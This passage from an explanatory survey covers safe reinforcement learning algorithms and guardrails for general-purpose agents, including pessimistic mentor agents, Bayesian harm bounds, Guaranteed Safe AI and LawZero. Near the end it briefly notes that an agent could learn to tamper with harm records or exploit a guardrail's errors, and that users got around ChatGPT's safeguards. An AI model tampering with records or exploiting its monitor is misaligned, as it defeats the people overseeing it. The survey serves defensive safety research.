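Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks with backup policies trained under the wrong dynamics. Over five repetitions, it met the constraint on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any comparison method that met the constraint. On the real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a backup policy from a physics-based simulator, and its average cost over the five repetitions stayed within the constraint. The researchers repeated the experiment with a backup policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on that policy while meeting the constraint.

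A good backup policy also speeds up learning, because the agent can start from it and improve it. In a navigation task, the researchers trained the backup policy, then halved the size of the goal. Agents that learned from scratch failed to solve the task within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the trained policy but used simple braking as its backup was safe and learned more slowly than SOOPER.

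### SBSRL: a minimum of information in every episode

The weight on SOOPER's bonus is hard to choose. In the cart-pole task, Wendl and colleagues lost the least reward with an intermediate weight. With a smaller one the agent explored too little to enlarge its safe region, and with a larger one it kept exploring at the expense of reward. Vignola and colleagues replace the bonus with a second constraint. Their algorithm, SBSRL, picks the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps the cost within budget under all sampled dynamics and also satisfies:

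expected total uncertainty along the path ≥ threshold

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the detour has a total uncertainty of 0.1. One hard stop adds 0.4 to the uncertainty and reduces the reward by 1. The car then takes the detour with a single hard stop and earns 9, while pure practice would earn nothing. If the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, the second constraint has no effect.

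Once no safe policy can reach the threshold, the agent has little left to learn from safe behaviour, so it drops the second constraint and keeps the policy with the highest reward. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is within ε of the best connected one, apart from a safety margin. As with ActSafe, the guarantee does not cover the reward earned during learning.

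The threshold in the theorem is

ε · s / (2 · G · T · β)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, G the largest reward or cost per step, and T the number of steps in an episode. With ε = 1, s = 0.1, G = 1, T = 100 and β = 2, it is 0.00025 for the entire episode. Almost any policy would meet such a low threshold. The car would take the detour until it had practically nothing left to learn there, and only then start to practise. Vignola and colleagues report that a larger threshold may speed up learning in practice, so a designer still has a number to tune.

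On the simulated pendulum, SBSRL with Gaussian processes reached good performance sooner than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes. A version of SBSRL with neural ensembles ran on a real race car, starting from a policy trained on recorded driving. In three repetitions, it earned more reward than that policy and remained safe while learning.

### SageDynX: exploring without resets

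When learning is split into episodes, someone has to put the race car back at the start after each one. SageDynX, by Prajapat and colleagues, learns in one continuous run. It always keeps a path back to a known safe set but doesn't have to take it. It also limits the state at every step, whereas the other three methods limit an expected total cost.

An agent that does not know its dynamics cannot steer exactly to a state it wants to learn about. SageDynX therefore looks for a plan that is safe under all plausible dynamics and reaches an uncertain state under at least one of them. Even if the agent misses that state, it learns from the data it collects on the way. For example, if there is no noise and small deviations neither grow nor shrink, a model of a car that is accurate to 1 cm per step can be off by at most 10 cm after ten steps. If the car ends up 15 cm from the predicted position,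 the model must have been wrong by more than 1 cm in at least one step, and the car has recorded that step.

In SageDynX, the agent compares two plans to decide whether to continue exploring. The optimistic plan has the highest reward possible under any plausible dynamics that would make it safe. The pessimistic plan must be safe under all plausible dynamics, and the agent judges it by a lower bound on its reward. In the example with the two routes, the optimistic plan is worth 30 and the pessimistic plan about 10, so exploration may lead to a higher reward. The optimistic plan also determines what the agent needs to learn. The car needs to learn about hard braking, but it can ignore how it handles in reverse. The agent stops exploring once the two values are close, even if it has never learned large parts of the dynamics.

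Prajapat and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone with six state variables and a simulated car with four, with ten repetitions. They measured how far each controller deviated from one that was given the true dynamics. SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much error as two comparison controllers. One of these never collected new data, and the other explored for 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car, before starting its task. The researchers chose the length of this exploration phase, so a shorter one might have reduced the difference.

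The theorem guarantees safety at every step, with high probability, and nearly optimal plans after a finite time. It requires the norm bounds and hard noise limit mentioned earlier, as well as a model that is already accurate inside the safe set. The agent must also be able to move between any two states in that set within a fixed time.

Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the data any algorithm would need, and conclude that SageDynX is close to optimal for the squared-exponential kernel. However, with n state variables, SageDynX's bound contains ln(1/ε) to the power 2n, while the lower bound contains it to the power n/2. For the drone at ε = 0.01, the bounds differ by a factor of about 900,000, ignoring constants.

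### Testing the guarantees

| Algorithm | How it explores | Guarantee for reward | What it limits | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Uncertainty first, then reward | Near-optimal at the end | Expected cost per episode | Needed |
| SOOPER | Bonus for uncertainty | Limited total loss during learning | Expected cost per episode | Needed |
| SBSRL | Minimum uncertainty per episode | Near-optimal at the end | Expected cost per episode | Needed |
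| SageDynX | Uncertainty that matters for the task | Near-optimal at the end, over a finite horizon | State at every step | Not needed |

All four theorems assume a calibrated model and known constants. The image-based version of ActSafe and the experiments on both race cars used neural ensembles, whose members can all fail to predict the same hazard, so the theorems do not cover these experiments. The safe runs on the race cars are still good evidence of safety, but only for similar cars on similar tasks.

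Three of the algorithms limit only expected cost, and the published results can hide single episodes that go far over the budget. In most of the SOOPER simulations, each reported cost is an average over 128 trajectories, so a few with very high costs might not be noticeable in the average.

SOOPER's rule may not keep the expected cost within budget when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 1, the model is perfect, and a car can take a shortcut where each step has a 1% chance of a crash that costs 90. Taking one step and then switching to the safe backup policy has an expected cost of 0.9, so the rule allows it. If the car doesn't crash, its cost so far is still zero, so the rule allows the next step too. Over 100 steps, the chance of a crash is 63% and the expected cost is about 57.

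The proof by Wendl and colleagues appears not to account for this because it assumes the time of the switch is fixed in advance. In this example the agent switches only after a crash, so the cost at the switch is much higher than the average used in the check. The argument holds if each action has only one possible outcome. A rule that also counted the risks the agent had survived would close the gap. SOOPER stayed safe in tests with random disturbances, so the problem may be small for systems in which a single step rarely leads to disaster.

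## Can the same reasoning limit harm from general-purpose agents?

In theory, worst-case planning can limit harm even when the environment is the whole world, if the models the agent considers plausible include a correct one. In practice, nobody can compute the worst case over a rich enough set of models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the theorems on a real general-purpose agent.

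The race cars and drones in earlier sections had a few state variables, and their engineers could write down what counted as a crash. An agent that runs a company's computers, answers its email and pays its bills affects people and institutions that nobody has modelled, and nobody can list in advance every way it could do damage.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent for such environments. It starts with a countable set of world models. Here a world model is any rule that predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's whole history and its next action. Each model has a prior weight, its probability before any data, and Bayes' rule updates this to a posterior weight as data arrive. At every step the agent does the following:

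1. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a share p of the total, for example 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward under the models it kept.
3. It draws one world model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn.
4. If the mentor would beat the worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

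The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe, much like the backup policies described earlier. The agent needs no cost function, because the safety theorem concerns unprecedented events, whether or not anyone has described them. For an event E that has never happened, such as the deletion of a company's only backup, the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time, with probability at least:

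1 − (1 − p) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world model, and c is the relative weight of a "doom" model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can therefore lower the doom model's weight relative to the true one. If p is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the doom model in its set. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

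This addresses the robot and ditch problem, in which five networks trained on data containing no slips all predicted safe ground. Cohen and Hutter's agent always has a model in which the untried action is a disaster, but it must consider very unlikely models. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires p = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor choose all the actions at first would help, because the data would raise the true model's weight. If that weight reached 0.5 before the agent took over, p could be 0.999995.

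The theorem assumes that:

- The agent's set of models contains the true environment.
- A program with limited time and memory can tell from the agent's history whether E has happened.
- The rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum.
- The agent has enough computing power to update and search all its models.

The mentor could still cause E, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to. The protection also ends once E has happened, because the rewards that follow show that the doom model is wrong.

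Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose that one more than half the time. However, the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. It also applies to harmless events, so the agent may be as cautious about a useful new program as about a dangerous one.

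*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a similar safety result for a related agent and shows that the agent's average loss compared with its best mentor shrinks to zero. It leaves computable approximations to future work.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail that checks the actions another agent proposes. Each hypothesis about the world gives a probability that an action will cause harm. The guardrail needs an upper bound on this probability under the true hypothesis, even though the true hypothesis is unknown.

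The method ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is valid for every action at every time.

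The guarantee holds because data from the true hypothesis do not raise the odds of its rivals on average, so the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The true hypothesis therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior weight, and the guardrail keeps it while its weight is above that level. The guarantee fails if the prior weight is zero, because no data can then raise it.

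Suppose the company's agent proposes to delete an old database, and the guardrail considers three hypotheses that began with equal weight:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the database | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Some staff use it, but there is a backup | 0.08 | 5% |
| Payroll depends on it, and there is no backup | 0.02 | 90% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 2.3%, so a guardrail that used this average with a 5% limit would permit the deletion. For δ = 5%, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or 0.017. With α = 0.01, the cautious guardrail keeps all three hypotheses, so its bound is 90% and it blocks the deletion. With α = 0.05, the guardrail would drop the payroll hypothesis and the bound would fall to 5%, but the theorem would guarantee that bound with a probability of only about 85%.

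Blocking the deletion is sensible here, since asking the payroll department would settle the matter. Caution becomes less practical with more hypotheses. If the true hypothesis had a prior weight of one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005. Any hypothesis that predicted disaster could then block an action with a posterior weight of only one in ten million.

Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its harm probability and uses the hypothesis with the largest product. In the example, this is again the payroll hypothesis. With enough data, the chosen hypothesis's harm probability is at least the true probability of harm, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data is needed. It also does not cover an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because the data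 such an agent produces are not independent.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the levers with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

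With a small α, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. At values in between, the cautious guardrail performed much like one that used the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. There are 1,024 possible lists with equal prior weight, so for δ = 5% the theorem requires α below about 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee when α is above about 0.001.

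The experiment therefore gives little practical reason to prefer the cautious bound, but its setup favours averaging. The researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution as the agent's prior, which makes the average correct over many episodes, but nobody can arrange such a match in the real world.

Limiting the risk of each action was also not enough. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of ending in an explosion.

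### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader programme with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does not. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail fits this pattern, with a weighted set of hypotheses as the world model.

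Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The programme is harder for some tasks than for others. For an AI that translates code from one programming language to another, the specification can require that both versions behave identically and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the code's inputs and possible attackers. For a household robot, the specification includes "no harm comes to humans", and the world model has to cover homes and the people in them.

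A safety proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model may be wrong at each step, the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows, as with the long rollouts described earlier.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can model people well enough. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the programme, asked how one could produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a set of possible behaviours certain to include what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such sets as a way to avoid predicting people exactly. But if the set includes every possible reaction to an email, some of those reactions will be disastrous and the verifier will reject every email. A narrower set may leave out the recipient's actual reaction.

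Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because an AI can cause harm by understanding one way to do it, while a model used to prevent harm has to cover every way. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people examine them.

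Harm is also hard to define. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts two accounts. On the causal account, a decision harms someone if it causes them harm. On the counterfactual account, it harms them if they would have been better off without it. If an agent deletes a file that another program was about to delete, the deletion counts as harm on the first account but not on the second.

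Proponents recommend starting with narrow specifications, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. For broader specifications, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a rule.

Even with an agreed definition of harm, the guardrail has to learn from records of it. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so an agent could learn to tamper with the records. Bengio and colleagues' cautious set can keep both hypotheses. If the "harm occurred" hypothesis also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

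Some critics thought the programme promised a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This makes the goal more realistic but does not prevent excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. In their experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action, but an agent balancing a power grid cannot stop so easily.

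Computation may be the hardest obstacle. Exact Bayesian updating over a rich set of models is intractable, and the guardrail must also search for a cautious hypothesis before each action. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate both, but the theorems do not cover the networks' errors. The agent may learn to exploit these errors, as a planner exploits errors in a dynamics model. Bengio has also said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*).

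### Work in 2025 and 2026

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build such a guardrail, called Scientist AI. LawZero's main safety result so far is a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which analyses a predictor that gets no reward for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as holding "under clearly stated conditions". The Canadian and German governments have since given LawZero C$300 million, partly for computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

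Related work has tested narrower guarantees on real language models. *BEAVER* (2025) computes sound bounds on the probability that a model's response has a given property, and tests them on five open-weight models. These bounds don't cover the effects of the text on the world. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) bounds the risk that an agent breaks a policy while using software tools, without assuming that errors are independent. For example, if a data leak requires two errors that each have a 10% chance, the risk is 1% if the errors are independent, but 10% if they always occur together.

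Other systems predict consequences without a guarantee. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes web agents that use a language model to simulate an action's outcome and proceed only if the model predicts success. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, includes only one study of probabilistic safety.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned a more direct test. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed, aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA cancelled the phase that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

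The programme moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on applications in cybersecurity, where engineers can specify much of what the software must do.
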